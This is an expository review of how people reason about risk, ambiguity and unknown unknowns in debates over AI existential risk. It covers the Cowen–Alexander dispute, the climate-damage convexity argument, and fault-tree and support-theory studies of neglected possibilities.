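# How the public reasons about unknown unknowns in arguments about AI risk

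## Risk, ambiguity and unknown unknowns

In public debate about artificial intelligence (AI), some researchers and campaigners warn that nobody can predict how the technology will develop, so nobody can rule out a disaster. Some of their opponents start from the same premise and conclude that there is little reason to worry. These arguments are often about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future.

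Psychologists, pollsters and risk communicators study how laypeople respond to uncertainty, though much of their evidence comes from older subjects such as medicine, nuclear power, gene technology and climate change. Their results are hard to interpret without more precise terms, because "uncertainty" covers several states of knowledge, and people may react to each differently.

### Three urns

The standard illustration comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), in which the economist Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine two urns of 100 balls each. A player bets on a colour, draws one ball at random, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour.

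A player draws a ball at random from an urn after checking that it holds exactly 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Nobody can say which colour will come out, but each has a 50% chance. This is a case of risk, because the possible outcomes and their odds are both known.

In the uncounted urn every ball is again red or black, but the player has no information about the proportion, and there may be anywhere from 0 to 100 red balls. This is ambiguity in the sense of knowing the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Ellsberg's own definition is broader and more psychological. He treats ambiguity as a quality of a person's information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity", and that determines the person's confidence in any estimate of the odds. On that definition ambiguity comes in degrees. A player who has drawn two sample balls from the uncounted urn, one red and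 one black, faces slightly less of it. Someone who hears experts contradict each other may face a great deal, even if the experts have a lot of data.

Asked for a number, a player might reasonably say 50% for red in either urn. The figure is identical and the grounds for it are very different, which is why Ellsberg thought that a probability alone leaves something out. (Most of the people he asked preferred to bet on the counted urn, a preference that psychologists call ambiguity aversion.)

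Describing arguments about AI requires another urn, which Ellsberg did not discuss. It is sealed, and the player has no description of its contents. It may hold red and black balls, green ones, or a wasp. Unknown unknowns are outcomes or causes that nobody has thought of, so they appear on no list and have no estimate. The wasp is strictly no longer an unknown unknown, because naming it means that somebody has thought of it.

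A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Probabilities over a complete list of outcomes add up to one, so a player who gives red 50% and black 50% has left nothing for anything else and has in effect declared the list complete. The usual repair is a catch-all category, an "all other causes" entry that stands for whatever the list leaves out:

P(red) + P(black) + P(anything else) = 1

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) give two examples of unknown unknowns in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of research on uncertainty. One is a criminal who is not on the list of suspects, and the other is a scientific mechanism that nobody has yet formulated. They note that it is generally hard to put a probability on such possibilities. The player with the sealed urn can add "anything else" to the list of possible outcomes, but has no count of balls from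 which to work out its probability.

The history of industrial hazards includes all three states of knowledge. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reviews how governments handled such hazards between 1896 and 2000. It classes asbestos since 1965 as a risk, because both the diseases and their probabilities were known. Its example of a known harm with unknown odds is the use of antibiotics in animal feed, which people feared would lead to resistance to those drugs in humans. Its example of ignorance is chlorofluorocarbons before 1974, when their damage to the ozone layer was an unknown impact, with no probability to look up.

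The names Knight and Rumsfeld recur throughout the literature. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In *Known and Unknown*, Donald Rumsfeld recalls the press briefing he gave as US defense secretary in 2002, which linked his name to "unknown unknowns", gaps in knowledge that nobody knows exist.

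Policy analysts also speak of deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. Deep uncertainty applies to a whole field of expertise, so it can include both ambiguity and unknown unknowns. For example, a panel is deeply uncertain if its members disagree about what the sealed urn holds and whether "drawing a ball" correctly describes what will happen next.

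### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can also be classified by its source. Chance, or aleatory uncertainty, is randomness in the world. Ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, is a lack of knowledge that somebody could at least in theory acquire. Van der Bles and colleagues use the example of a person who tosses a coin and covers it without looking. Before the toss, the outcome is a matter of chance. Once the coin has landed, only ignorance remains, although ½ is still a sensible probability for heads. If the coin came from a trickster, it may have two heads, and the doubt then extends to the whole model of the coin, which is much harder to express as a number.

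All the uncertainty in drawing from the counted urn comes from chance. The uncounted urn adds ignorance, because its proportion of red balls is fixed but unknown. Anyone could remove that ignorance by tipping out the balls and counting them, though each draw would still depend on chance. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely ignorance. It attributes this to the lack of historical data, large gaps in risk analysis and the uneven distribution of information within the field. It predicts that the problem will last as long as developers keep building systems whose decisions they can barely explain.

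Authors do not use these labels consistently, which makes studies hard to compare. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for designers of medical decision aids, treats "ambiguity" as another name for epistemic uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* brings up ambiguity aversion when discussing chance. The second paper also describes reactions to chance as relatively well studied and reactions to admitted ignorance as much less so. Since warnings about AI mostly involve admitted ignorance, results from gambling experiments may not apply to them.

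### Why a new technology involves all of these at once

Knight thought that when a probability can't be measured, the usual reason is that the case is too unusual to group with similar cases whose results could be counted. New technologies fit that description. Ellsberg's list of matters likely to seem ambiguous included the results of research and development, the performance of a new president and the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent.

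Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the most advanced AI presents a worse problem than the one Knight described. They compare it with the regulation of medicines. Regulators do not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, so only the probability is unknown. With advanced AI, according to the paper, nobody can list all the harms that would need probabilities.

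Their point shows up in the formula that insurers use for total losses over a period *t*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events and each Z is the size of one loss. An actuary can estimate both for house fires from past records, but nobody can estimate either for an event that no one has conceived of.

A single forecast about AI can combine risk, ambiguity and unknown unknowns. A developer who has run a system on ten thousand routine queries can estimate how often it will err on similar ones, which is close to risk. Whether an AI system will help someone make a biological weapon is a matter of ambiguity, because the outcome has been identified but experts disagree about its likelihood. Users may also find applications that no tester imagined, with consequences that nobody anticipated, and these are unknown unknowns. The error rate is the easiest of the three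 to measure, but it provides very little information about the other two.

Events can move between risk, ambiguity and unknown unknowns as people think about them. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those that nobody has imagined, those that somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Writing a detailed scenario moves an event out of the unimagined group. The US government already asks insurers for something similar. In a 2024 exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Such scenarios turn some unknown unknowns into ambiguity, but nobody can say how many remain. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) therefore recommends an ample buffer in any assessment to allow for failures that the assessors have not foreseen.

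### From ignorance to a conclusion

Many participants in the debate nevertheless state a p(doom), their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Published figures range from 0% (the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to 99.9% or more (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). The figures are not strictly comparable, because people differ over what counts as doom, what period they mean and what they assume will happen first. There is also no series of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so a p(doom) of 10% is someone's degree of belief. It is closer to a bet on the uncounted urn, or the sealed one, than to a bet on the counted urn. A listener used to weather forecasts could easily mistake it for a measured risk.

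Other speakers decline to give a number and argue from the ignorance itself. The two-way argument runs:

1. Experts are deeply uncertain about how advanced AI will turn out.
2. Deep uncertainty makes outcomes much worse than expected as credible as outcomes much better than expected.
3. Deep uncertainty therefore cannot by itself justify calm.

The European Environment Agency expressed a related idea about older technologies when it described ignorance as the source of both scientific discoveries and unpleasant surprises. The two-way argument opposes the inference from "nobody can predict this" to "it will be fine", which the blogger Scott Alexander named the safe uncertainty fallacy. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Whether the two-way argument is sound remains in dispute.

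### Four things that a study can measure

Whether an argument is sound and what it does to an audience are separate questions, and the effect on an audience has several parts. Van der Bles and colleagues group the possible effects under cognition, emotion, trust, and behaviour and decision-making. In studies of AI risk these become:

- **Belief:** what a person takes to be true or likely, such as the chance of a catastrophe this century.
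- **Worry:** how anxious the person feels about it.
- **Trust in the speaker:** whether the person thinks the speaker competent and sincere.
- **Support for action:** what the person would do or have others do, such as backing a law or a pause in development.

Medical research suggests that perceived risk, worry and trust in the information do not all rise and fall together, so a pollster cannot measure one and infer the rest. Han and colleagues, whose work the review describes, told people their risk of colon cancer either as a single figure or as a range. In focus groups with 48 American adults, a range of 5% to 13% worried most participants more than a single figure of 9%, though some reacted the other way or saw no difference. In follow-up experiments, a range in plain text raised both worry and perceived risk, while a range shown on a bar graph lowered both. Neither the range nor the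 layout had an overall effect on how credible people found the information.

In an experiment by Van der Bles and colleagues, admitting uncertainty lowered trust in a number but did not necessarily lower trust in the person who gave it.

What people want done about AI depends on the stakes and the alternatives, as well as on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 2% may still want strict rules because the loss would be so large, while someone who puts it at 30% may oppose the same rules because they think no government could enforce them. Uncertainty can also lead people to put off a choice. In a hypothetical choice that Tversky and Shafir gave to students, those who did not know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book a holiday than those who knew their result, and were willing to pay a small sum to postpone the decision. A survey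 that offered only "book" and "don't book" would have missed this, and a poll that asks only whether people support or oppose AI development could miss a similar wish to wait.

The evidence on all four outcomes is mixed, and the review found little systematic work on admitted ignorance. Three rival accounts of how lay people respond to arguments from unknown unknowns therefore remain possible. The first is that uncertainty reassures people, who conclude that if nobody knows, there is no need to change course. The second is that uncertainty alarms people, who imagine bad outcomes and want protection from them. The third is that trust matters more than either effect, and people judge the danger mainly by whether they trust those who describe the technology and those who control it.

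## Whether uncertainty really cuts both ways

Before psychologists can call a lay reaction to uncertainty a mistake, they need to know what reaction the uncertainty would justify. The two-way argument is one answer. In March 2023, the bloggers Tyler Cowen and Scott Alexander disagreed over a very similar argument. Both accepted that AI is extremely hard to predict, but they drew opposite conclusions from this.

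### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen set out his view in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a blog post that The Free Press republished as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. He thinks most living Americans have spent their lives in an unusual calm, with their country dominant abroad and no truly radical change in technology. He says AI will end the calm in technology, and he expects the change to panic many people and disorient the rest.

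Cowen's main precedent is the printing press. It helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests that it had a part in Europe's wars of religion. Nobody in Gutenberg's day had any real idea what was coming, and Cowen argues that the same was true of fire and fossil fuels. Yet he thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the printing press.

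Cowen calls his position "radical agnosticism". He argues that every specific scenario for the distant future is fairly unlikely, including human extinction. He accepts that extinction could happen, but so could many other remote things, and he sees no reason to be especially impressed by this one.

Cowen also has a theory about why intelligent people become so worried. Destroying is easier than creating, so a story in which everything blows up is simple to tell, while a story in which a whole society adapts to a new technology has too many interacting parts for anyone to follow. People who start from a blank page and keep arguing will therefore, he argues, grow steadily more pessimistic. He thinks they have convinced themselves that the future is more predictable than it is, and that their pessimism mostly reflects which stories are easy to tell. He writes that at some point a person's "inner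 Hayekian" should step in, referring to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how little any single mind can know about a society.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He replies that we can't stay on the ground, because the period of calm is ending anyway. A country that held back on AI would still suffer the upheaval and quite possibly get nothing in return. China might take the lead, and he sees no prospect of an international agreement. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks. He nevertheless supports work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, and has funded some of it.

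### Alexander's reply

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimated a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction, so he agreed that things would probably be fine, but he objected to how Cowen seemed to reach that conclusion. He asked readers to imagine that astronomers had spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and hardly anyone would find that uncertainty reassuring.

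Alexander then looked for a missing premise that could rescue Cowen's argument, and rejected three candidates.

**Disasters that kill everyone are very rare.** On this reading, people should keep to a very low estimate unless they have strong evidence for a higher one. Alexander answers that no starship has arrived before, so there is no record to consult, and that each side can construct one that suits its case. Humans have made about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming and none has wiped them out, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But about a dozen times a more intelligent species has grown out of an earlier one, such as *Homo erectus* out of *Homo habilis*, and in Alexander's telling the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a rate of about 100%. The result depends on the reference class, the group of past cases used to calculate the rate. Users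 of LessWrong, a forum with a long history of arguments about AI risk, call this exchange "reference class tennis".

**Extinction is only one possibility among many.** On this argument, if there are a hundred ways things could go, extinction has perhaps a 1% chance. But counting possibilities doesn't show how likely each one is. In the starship example, the aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, or they might have died long ago. Inventing more stories about them would lower the estimated danger without making the ship any safer.

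**Some people treat an unproven danger as zero.** Alexander compares this with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. By his account, doctors found no study of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did, although there was also no evidence that it didn't.

He also complains that Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5–10% or 1%.

### Testing the precedents

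Alexander identifies a real gap in Cowen's post, since the step from "nobody can foresee this" to "extinction should not impress you" does rely on ignorance. But Cowen's advice to go ahead also relies on his claims about China, the benefits of AI and the end of the calm. Alexander's reply does not discuss the plane or the claim that standing still is impossible. Cowen's claims may be false, but they are ordinary reasons and involve no fallacy.

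They are also predictions, which is a problem for Cowen. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, but he also holds that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such a technology. If ignorance rules out a forecast of extinction, it should also rule out his forecast.

His historical record is also less reassuring than it looks. Had an earlier invention killed everyone, nobody would be here to add it to the list. Even at face value, a clean record does not imply a risk of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a rate from a short record, gives the chance that something will happen next time as

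(k + 1) / (n + 2)

where it has happened k times in n cases. No extinctions in 100 inventions gives 1/102, or about 1%. Twelve exterminations in twelve cases gives 13/14, or about 93%. Neither figure is as extreme as the ones in Alexander's example, and 1% would be a lot for the death of everyone. But the formula is no help in choosing between the two records, and it assumes at the outset that every possible rate is equally likely.

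The starship example has a weakness too. People would fear the ship partly because of what they know about it. A ship that size has crossed the space between stars, so its builders must be far more powerful than humans. If astronomers had detected an object and knew nothing else about it, not even whether it was bigger than a grain of dust, people would know less and be much less alarmed. Alexander's example shows that ignorance does not make something safe, but the danger in it comes from a belief about the visitors' power, and people have to argue for the equivalent belief about AI.

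Alexander does not consider a more charitable reading of Cowen. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that machine-learning researchers disagree about AI risk partly because some are more "conservative" than others about what abstract theory can show without relevant data. Cowen may be conservative in this sense, and mean that a long chain of untested reasoning is weak evidence that should not change anyone's initial view very much. That is a sensible attitude to evidence, but it leaves open what the initial view should be, which is most of the dispute when the technology is unprecedented.

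### Counting outcomes

Alexander objects that counting scenarios assumes somebody has divided the future into equally likely pieces. The same problem arises with AI, where dividing the outcomes differently changes the estimated chance of extinction even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. If the four listed outcomes are that AI cures diseases, replaces most jobs, stalls, or kills everyone, equal shares give extinction a 25% chance. Splitting extinction into deaths by engineered disease, by war and by famine makes it three of six outcomes, or 50%. Splitting the cures into ten separate diseases instead makes extinction one of thirteen outcomes, or about 8%.

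Cowen has a stronger case when he says that any detailed scenario is unlikely, but the chances of unlikely scenarios add up. If there are thirty routes to disaster, each with a 1% chance, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them happens is 30%. The same arithmetic applies to good outcomes.

People who bet on the future of AI face this problem. Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* is a prediction market on why AI with broadly human-level abilities might turn out well. According to a note on the market, splitting an outcome into many subcategories can lead people to give it more probability. The market also has a catch-all option for something wonderful that no other option describes well. In one copy of the page, this option was at 8%, with a warning that its meaning may change if other options are added.

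Psychologists have also studied this bias in lists of causes, and it gives some support to Cowen's "illusion of predictability." Someone who spends years dividing disaster into separate scenarios may well come to overestimate its likelihood, and an enthusiast who spends years listing the benefits could overestimate those too.

Alexander writes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%, and that anyone who gives another figure needs a specific case for it. His rule applies what philosophers call the principle of indifference to two outcomes, true and false. Under this principle, people treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them.

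The rule gives inconsistent probabilities when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose that every bloxor has exactly one colour. Someone who knew nothing else would have to give 50% each to red, blue and green, which adds up to 150%. Similarly, "Will AI kill everyone?" gets 50% as a yes-or-no question, but extinction gets 33% if the options are extinction, survival under human control and survival under AI control. (Alexander's own 33% comes from his judgement of the arguments, so the match is a coincidence.) His complaint about dividing up the aliens' intentions therefore applies to his own rule.

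A weaker version of the rule still holds. Anyone who calls extinction either a distant possibility or a likely outcome is claiming to know something, and should give a reason.

Without agreed odds, each side tends to ask the other for proof. Cowen discussed AI with the economist Russ Roberts in an interview he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023). The episode description reports his view that the worriers need a more convincing case, and that they would give up too much freedom to reduce a risk that is far from certain. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, a sceptical LessWrong post, made the reverse demand, objecting that the post attacked many doom scenarios without presenting a scenario in which humanity survives in the long term. But failing to prove disaster or describe survival in detail does not make either outcome impossible.

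### When damage accelerates

The economics of climate change offers a version of the two-way argument that does not depend on counting scenarios. In *Scientific uncertainty and climate change*, Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) answered people who cite uncertainty about warming as a reason not to cut emissions. They showed that if each extra degree of warming does more harm than the one before, greater uncertainty can raise the expected damage even when the average forecast stays the same.

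The simplest example is damage equal to the square of some quantity x:

| What people know about x | Average x | Average damage (x²) |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 3 | 3 | 9 |
| It is 2 or 4, with even odds | 3 | (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 |
| It is 1 or 5, with even odds | 3 | (1 + 25) / 2 = 13 |

If x turns out to be 1 instead of 3, damage falls by 8. If it turns out to be 5, damage rises by 16. The good surprise and the bad one are equally likely and equally far from 3, but the bad one matters twice as much. In general,

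average of x² = (average of x)² + variance of x

where the variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For an even chance of 1 or 5, that is 9 + 4 = 13. The exact square is not essential. By a theorem known as Jensen's inequality, the average damage exceeds the damage at the average x for any curve that bends upwards in this way.

Lewandowsky and colleagues applied this to climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. They simulated possible values with an average of 3°C and changed only the spread. Raising the standard deviation from 0.5°C to 2.5°C increased the average damage from 9.27 to 14.83 units and the chance of more than 5°C of warming from 0.06% to 14.5%.

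Mild outcomes also became more common, with the chance of a sensitivity below 2°C rising from about 1% to 42.5%. Someone who looked only at how often things turn out well would have preferred the wider spread and missed the few very hot cases that account for much of the damage.

A similar result holds for sea walls, but for a different reason. If the sea will certainly rise by half a metre, raising the wall by half a metre keeps the risk of flooding constant. If half a metre is only the average forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, the wall has to go up by about a metre to do the same. This follows from the statistics of extreme water levels and requires no assumption about the cost of floods.

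Critics suspect that this reasoning is a trick, because any news seems to justify more worry. In 2013 the UN's climate panel lowered the bottom of its range for climate sensitivity and withdrew its best estimate of 3°C. Freeman, Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Climate Sensitivity Uncertainty* (2015), argued that under reasonable assumptions both changes may be bad news, since lowering the bottom of the range also implies wider uncertainty. The Institute for Energy Research, an American energy advocacy group, cited their paper as an extreme case of researchers turning good news into grounds for alarm.

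In the table, an even chance of 2 or 4 gives an average damage of 10. If only the bottom drops, to 1, the average falls to (1 + 16) / 2 = 8.5. It rises above 10 only if the top also rises, as it does with an even chance of 1 or 5. The critics are right that a lower bottom does not by itself justify more worry. But more worry is reasonable if the lower bottom comes with evidence that the top could be higher than people thought.

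### Whether the result applies to AI

In the climate case, x is a temperature, and several lines of evidence put its likely value near 3°C. What x would be for AI is not obvious. One candidate is how far the abilities of AI systems exceed people's ability to control them. Damage might well accelerate as that gap grows, since people can correct small failures and might not be able to correct a large one. But nobody has measured the gap or plotted how damage changes with it.

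The calculation also leaves out unknown unknowns, as the insurers' formula does. Even for the climate, Wagner and Zeckhauser warn in *Deep and persistent climate uncertainty* that people cannot even guess at some possible outcomes and should expect major surprises.

The result applies to uncertainty about a quantity, such as temperature, but not to uncertainty about the probability of a single fixed loss. This limit is easy to overlook in debates about p(doom). Suppose one adviser puts the chance of extinction at exactly 10%, and another thinks it is either 0% or 20%, with even odds. The second adviser is less certain, but the expected loss is the same, because the average of 0% and 20% is 10%.

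Lewandowsky and colleagues extend their analysis to disagreement among experts. They show that if the average estimate stays the same, wider disagreement makes a high risk of passing a dangerous temperature more likely, though it also makes a low risk more likely. If the loss would be total in every case, the two effects cancel out, so disagreement over p(doom) does not in itself make AI more dangerous.

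Uncertainty can even lower an estimate. Someone whose p(doom) is 99.9% has left almost no room for mistakes in their reasoning, and should lower the figure if Cowen persuades them that the future is hard to predict.

### Benefits, delay and irreversible loss

The table has no column for benefits, which may also accelerate. Suppose a technology does x² of harm and 2x² of good. If x is certain to be 3, the net gain is 18 − 9 = 9. If x has an even chance of being 1 or 5, the expected net gain is 26 − 13 = 13. More uncertainty makes this technology more attractive, for the same reason it made warming look worse. Cowen expects immense benefits from cheaper intelligence. The climate result doesn't prove him wrong, but he does need to compare the harm curve with the benefit curve.

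Delay also has risks. Lewandowsky and colleagues point out that continuing to emit carbon dioxide is an active decision, even if people think of it as doing nothing. The same is true of pausing AI, which might leave diseases uncured or let a less careful developer catch up. Lewandowsky and colleagues also report a standard criticism of the precautionary principle, the rule that people should avoid a potentially harmful activity even when the size of the harm is uncertain. Critics say the rule gives no guidance when the precaution has dangers of its own, as when a country cuts emissions by building more nuclear plants.

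The effects of protective measures are also uncertain. In the second part of their work, Lewandowsky and colleagues found in simulations that greater uncertainty about the climate makes emission cuts more likely to fail to hold warming to a target such as 2°C. They conclude that this uncertainty makes limiting emissions more important. In the AI debate, a sceptic could use the same kind of finding to doubt that a particular rule would work at all.

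How much these costs matter depends on whether people could undo a mistake. Suppose that a new technology will turn out to be worth either +10 or −10, with even odds, and there are two ways to proceed:

- **Try it now.** If people can withdraw it after a bad start for a loss of only 1, trying it is worth (10 − 1) / 2 = 4.5 on average. If they cannot withdraw it, trying it is worth (10 − 10) / 2 = 0.
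- **Wait and study it.** Suppose that waiting reveals which kind of technology it is, but uses up 2 of the possible benefit. People then adopt it only if it is good, and waiting is worth (8 + 0) / 2 = 4.

Trying the reversible technology at once is slightly better than waiting, but waiting is much better for the irreversible one. The case for waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If people waited, learned nothing and went ahead anyway, the average would be (8 − 10) / 2 = −1, which is worse than not waiting.

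Extinction is the extreme case of a loss that nobody can undo. No later benefit can make up for it, and no one is left to learn from it. Fire burned down towns, but the survivors could rebuild in stone and pass laws about chimneys. Cowen's precedents are good ones if people could recover from the worst outcomes of AI in the same way, but they are much less informative if those outcomes are permanent. His post does not directly address whether they are, although most of the case for caution depends on the answer.

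His reply to the plane objection raises the same question. Even if the world has to board some plane eventually, it must still decide whether to take the next one or spend more time checking the engines. Waiting is worthwhile only if inspectors know what to look for and the delay doesn't harm the passengers too much. People who accept that AI is deeply uncertain can still disagree about both conditions.

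### What survives of the two-way argument

The second step of the two-way argument treats very bad and very good surprises as equally credible, which is the principle of indifference again. Someone who does not know the odds cannot know that they are equal. The argument needs only the weaker premise that not knowing how AI will turn out is no reason to think a disaster unlikely. Alexander is therefore right to call it a fallacy to treat deep uncertainty by itself as grounds for calm. By the same reasoning, it is also a mistake to conclude that AI will end badly because nobody knows what will happen.

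The repaired argument does not establish a probability of catastrophe or a policy. To reach either, people need a view on whether the harm accelerates faster than the benefit, whether they could reverse the harm, and what they would lose and learn by waiting. These questions are partly factual, so evidence can help answer them even when nobody can list every outcome.

This makes it harder to identify errors in what laypeople say. A man who tells an interviewer "nobody knows what AI will do, so I'm not worried" may be committing the safe uncertainty fallacy. He may also believe that a pause would fail, that his country would fall behind, or that worrying is pointless because he can't influence the outcome. Those beliefs could be wrong without being fallacious. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities with a survey that records only that he is not worried, so they have to ask him for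 his reasons or vary the uncertainty in an experiment and see whether his answer changes.

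## The view that people hear uncertainty as reassurance

People might stay calm about an unpredictable technology because they don't think about dangers that nobody has described to them. They might also want the technology to be safe, and treat any doubt about the danger as a reason to believe it's safe. Either habit could lead them into what Alexander calls the safe uncertainty fallacy. Psychologists have better evidence for the first habit than for the second, though most of that evidence comes from everyday problems and general-knowledge quizzes.

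### A car that will not start

Engineers who assess a complicated system often draw a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways it could fail under a few headings. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reproduces one for radioactive waste in a salt mine, with branches for causes including a meteorite strike, volcanic activity and accidental drilling. Nobody has centuries of records from such mines, so an estimate of their safety depends on whether the person who drew the tree thought of everything.

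The same psychologists had already tested whether readers notice a missing branch. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a car that will not start, a failure familiar to most drivers. Their full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a catch-all, "All Other Problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car would not start, and estimated how many of the delays came from each branch. Other students did the same with a shorter tree, which kept the catch-all but only three of the six named branches.

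Cutting a branch from a diagram does not make cars more reliable, so anyone who noticed the gap would move the missing share to the catch-all. On the full tree, students attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to the ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. With the first three branches gone, the figure for "All Other Problems" should have been

19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%

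The students who saw that tree put it at 14.0%. The results for all the shortened trees were similar:

| Who judged | Branches cut | Catch-all on the full tree | Catch-all on the short tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

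In the first row, the three missing branches accounted for 39 percentage points, but the catch-all gained only about 6 of them. The rest went to the causes still listed. The battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%, although the students had received no new information about batteries.

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as laypeople. That may be a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into the catch-all, while students who saw the same short tree moved 16%. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same bias, also found that people who knew more about a subject adjusted more accurately, though still not fully.

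In a follow-up study that bears more directly on reassurance, people who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall likelihood of starting failures than people who saw the full tree. Leaving out causes therefore made the whole danger look smaller, as well as changing how people divided it up.

A more charitable explanation is that readers assume whoever drew the diagram included the main causes. A student who knows little about cars could reasonably take a missing branch as a sign that the cause seldom matters. This is less plausible for a mechanic, who knows that ignitions fail. Whatever the reason, people treat the list in front of them as nearly complete, and someone who learns about AI from a short list of harms may do the same.

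Specialists make similar omissions when the stakes are much higher. Slovic and colleagues cite a reactor at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that had five emergency cooling systems. Its designers had not kept the electrical cables apart, and a single fire damaged all five systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls.

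Outside the laboratory, the geographer Robert Kates observed in 1962 that people on flood plains seemed to treat the worst recent flood as the limit of what could happen, and had great difficulty imagining a flood that had never occurred. Sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and fall as memories fade. Slovic and colleagues attribute this behaviour to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind, and unknown unknowns have no examples.

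### How descriptions change probabilities

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation of such results. In ordinary probability theory, an event has the same probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler proposed that people instead judge descriptions, and that two descriptions of the same event can lead to different judgments. In their model, a person's probability for A as opposed to B is

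P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s, or "support", is how strong the evidence for a description seems to that person. A broad description usually gets less support than its parts get when somebody spells them out, because people don't think of all the parts unaided. Tversky and Koehler call the spelling out "unpacking".

Suppose that a driver whose car won't start gives 4 points of support to "the battery" and 4 to "something other than the battery". (The points are invented for illustration.) She would put each at 4/8, or 50%. A friend then asks her to choose between the battery and "the fuel, the ignition or anything else". These are the same possibilities as before, but now she thinks about each of them and gives the fuel 3 points, the ignition 3 and anything else 2. The chance that the battery is not to blame becomes

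(3 + 3 + 2) / (3 + 3 + 2 + 4) = 8/12, or about 67%

and the battery falls to 33%. She has learned nothing about her car.

Her answers can also add up to more than 100%, even when only one cause can be at fault. If the friend asks about one cause at a time, and she gives "some other cause" 4 points each time, she would put the battery at 4/8 (50%), the fuel at 3/7 (43%) and the ignition at 3/7 (43%), for a total of 136%. Tversky and Koehler call this subadditivity, and report that experiments confirmed it.

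Nobody can unpack unknown unknowns into specific causes, as the friend did with the fuel and the ignition. People therefore give the catch-all category only the support they would give one vague phrase, however many causes it contains. Tversky and Koehler also report that subadditivity is stronger when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies. The car experiment asked for frequencies, as a number of delays out of 100, so people might neglect the catch-all even more when they judge a single event with no past record. This extrapolation would need its own test.

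Support theory can also predict alarm, because disasters can be unpacked too. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting one branch of the fault tree into two made it seem more important, and a campaigner could split "AI goes wrong" in the same way. People are reassured only if they hear about ordinary futures in more detail than catastrophic ones. Cowen believes that the AI debate describes catastrophic futures in more detail, because stories of destruction are easier to tell. If he is right, neglecting unlisted possibilities would make people who follow the debate closely more afraid, and would mainly reassure people who have never seen a list of AI disasters.

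### Asking people what they do not know

If people are overconfident because they overlook missing information, reminding them of it should make them less confident. *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) tested this in three studies.

In the first, 134 students at the University of Colorado answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. For three of the questions they also listed their reasons for feeling more or less sure. Later they rated each reason from 1 (completely known) to 7 (completely unknown). The students were right 62.2% of the time on these questions and on average expected to be right 67.4% of the time. Those whose reasons dealt more with missing information were less overconfident, by 3.8 percentage points for each step on the scale. However, the cause could run the other way, because students who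 already felt unsure might have been more likely to write about what they did not know.

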